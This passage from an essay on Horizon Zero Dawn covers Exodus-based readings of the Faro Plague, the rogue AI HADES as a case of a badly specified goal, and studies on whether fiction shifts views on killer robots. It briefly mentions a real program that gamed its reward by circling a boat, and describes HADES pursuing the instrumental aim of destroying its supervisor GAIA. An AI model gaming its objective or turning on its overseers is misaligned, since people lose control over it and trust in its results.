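The religious reading begins with the names. "Faro" sounds exactly like "Pharaoh", Faro's robots belong to the Chariot line, and the disaster they cause is a plague. In the Book of Exodus, God sends plagues on Egypt because Pharaoh won't free the enslaved Israelites, and Pharaoh's chariots later sink into the seabed while chasing the Israelites.

Bosman and van Wieringen draw a parallel between the Egyptian army and Faro's. In their interpretation, the Egyptian army's military advantage destroys it, because its heavy chariots get stuck in mud that people on foot could cross. Faro's weapons likewise destroy the society that built them.

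This is one of the better-supported readings, because Guerrilla has named *The Ten Commandments*, a 1956 film about the Exodus, as an inspiration for some of the main quests. Sobeck's company also shares its name with Miriam, the sister of Moses. Rebekah Dyer, another scholar whom CDAMM discusses, compares Aloy to Miriam and to David fighting Goliath. Bosman and van Wieringen reject the comparison to David, reasonably, since it would fit nearly every game with large monsters.

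The parallel with Exodus is limited because nobody sends the Faro Plague as a punishment, it kills the innocent along with the guilty, and no people is freed at the end.

The boldest part of the argument concerns a slip of the tongue. In one recording, project member Jackson Frye tries to say the Hail Mary after taking a lethal dose of drugs. He asks Mary to pray for sinners at the hour of "our debt", then corrects himself to "death". Bosman and van Wieringen connect the slip with debt slavery in the Bible and with original sin, the Christian doctrine that each generation inherits the guilt of the first humans. In their view, Aloy's generation inherits a similar debt from the people who built the Chariot robots.

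The writers must have put the slip there on purpose, but it has a simpler explanation. A dying, drugged man could easily confuse the prayer with the Lord's Prayer, which in some versions includes the words "forgive us our debts". The larger idea doesn't depend on him, because Aloy's people do have to deal with machines that somebody else built and abandoned.

CDAMM's reading of the ending is gloomier than most critics'. It claims that Aloy steps onto the same capitalist treadmill as her ancestors and can only delay the next apocalypse. This is hard to reconcile with the ending players see, in which an alliance of former enemies defeats HADES.

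### Has anyone read it as a story about the wrong goal?

AI safety researchers seem to have written almost nothing about *Horizon*. The Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two websites where many of them discuss their work, don't appear to have a post devoted to the game, though some posts may well mention it in passing. Researchers who want to illustrate a badly chosen goal have simpler, real examples, such as the program that drove its boat in circles.

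Critics and fans sometimes arrive at similar ideas without using the researchers' terms. Gamer_152 describes HADES as starting its job of wiping out life and understanding that it had to destroy GAIA first to finish, which fairly describes an instrumental aim. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction explains that the machines turned feral without GAIA to guide the function that builds them, and that HADES wants only to destroy because GAIA no longer takes control back. This matches one of the four diagnoses, the loss of a supervisor. It explains HEPHAESTUS well but HADES only in part, because Nemesis had sabotaged HADES, which players learned only in 2022.

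CDAMM comes closest to reading the story in terms of misspecification, but its reading rests on a mistake. It says that HADES went rogue and destroyed every version of the Earth that GAIA made, "regardless of its success". In the games, HADES cleared away three failed attempts and left the fourth alone for centuries, until the signal changed it. If its instructions had told it to destroy every version, HADES would be a clear example of a machine that does harm by following a bad order.

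The writer for VICE concluded from the logs that humanity had computerised things that should have kept a human safety net, and summed up this more practical lesson as "No reliable failsafe: no realistic future." This is closer to an engineer's view than most of the scholarship is, because it concerns a missing safeguard rather than the robots' motives.

Popular accounts tend to merge the two disasters. GamesRadar's *As Sony trots out an AI-powered Aloy, Horizon Zero Dawn fans revel* says that a rogue AI destroyed the world, and Christ and Pop Culture also names advanced AI as the cause. The Chariot robots run on some kind of AI, but nothing suggests that they have a mind like GAIA's or HADES's. Treating all these machines as one rogue AI implies that people shouldn't build AI, which fits the story badly because everyone in Aloy's world is alive thanks to GAIA, which is also an AI.

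### What influence can anyone show?

*Horizon Zero Dawn* has reached many people, but we can't tell from its sales figures how many buyers finished the game, listened to the recordings or thought differently about autonomous weapons afterwards.

To measure such an effect, researchers would have to compare people who play the game with similar people who don't. They could ask both groups about military robots before and after the first group plays, and again some months later to see whether any change lasted. No published study seems to have done this with *Horizon*.

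The nearest evidence concerns other stories. Condis cites a 2018 survey in which Matthew Schneider-Mayerson questioned 161 American readers of climate fiction. Most said the books had helped them imagine possible futures. Many also reported helplessness, sadness, anger or guilt, and Schneider-Mayerson warns that such feelings may lead people to avoid the subject. The survey relied on readers' own accounts, and people who choose climate fiction are often already worried about the climate.

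Schneider-Mayerson and several colleagues followed this up in 2020 with an experiment in which they assigned people stories to read. The climate stories had small effects on beliefs and attitudes immediately afterwards, but the researchers could no longer detect them a month later. A 40-hour game might leave a stronger impression than a short story, or its players might mostly remember the combat.

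Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) studied a subject closer to the Faro Plague in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, which surveyed Americans about "killer robots". People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Among the keenest science fiction fans, the link was stronger when the researchers mentioned popular culture before asking for their views. The films may have changed people's minds, or people who distrust such weapons may be drawn to such films. The study was about films, so it can't show how *Horizon* affects its players' views.

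Fiction can also have influence through one powerful viewer. In 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his top general whether something like that could really happen. The general reported that it could, and the following year Reagan signed a directive on computer security. Nobody has documented anything comparable for *Horizon*.

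There is better evidence that fans use the game to talk about real AI. In March 2025, a leaked video showed a Sony prototype in which an AI-driven Aloy answered a player's spoken questions in a synthetic voice. GamesRadar quotes a fan who wrote that "the entire game is a warning against this kind of nonsense". Ashly Burch, who voices both Aloy and Sobeck, responded in a video. Guerrilla had told her that the demonstration wasn't in active development and used none of her performance, but she was still worried about her profession. American videogame actors were on strike at the time, partly over AI, and she said they were asking for consent, fair pay and openness about how companies use digital copies of them.
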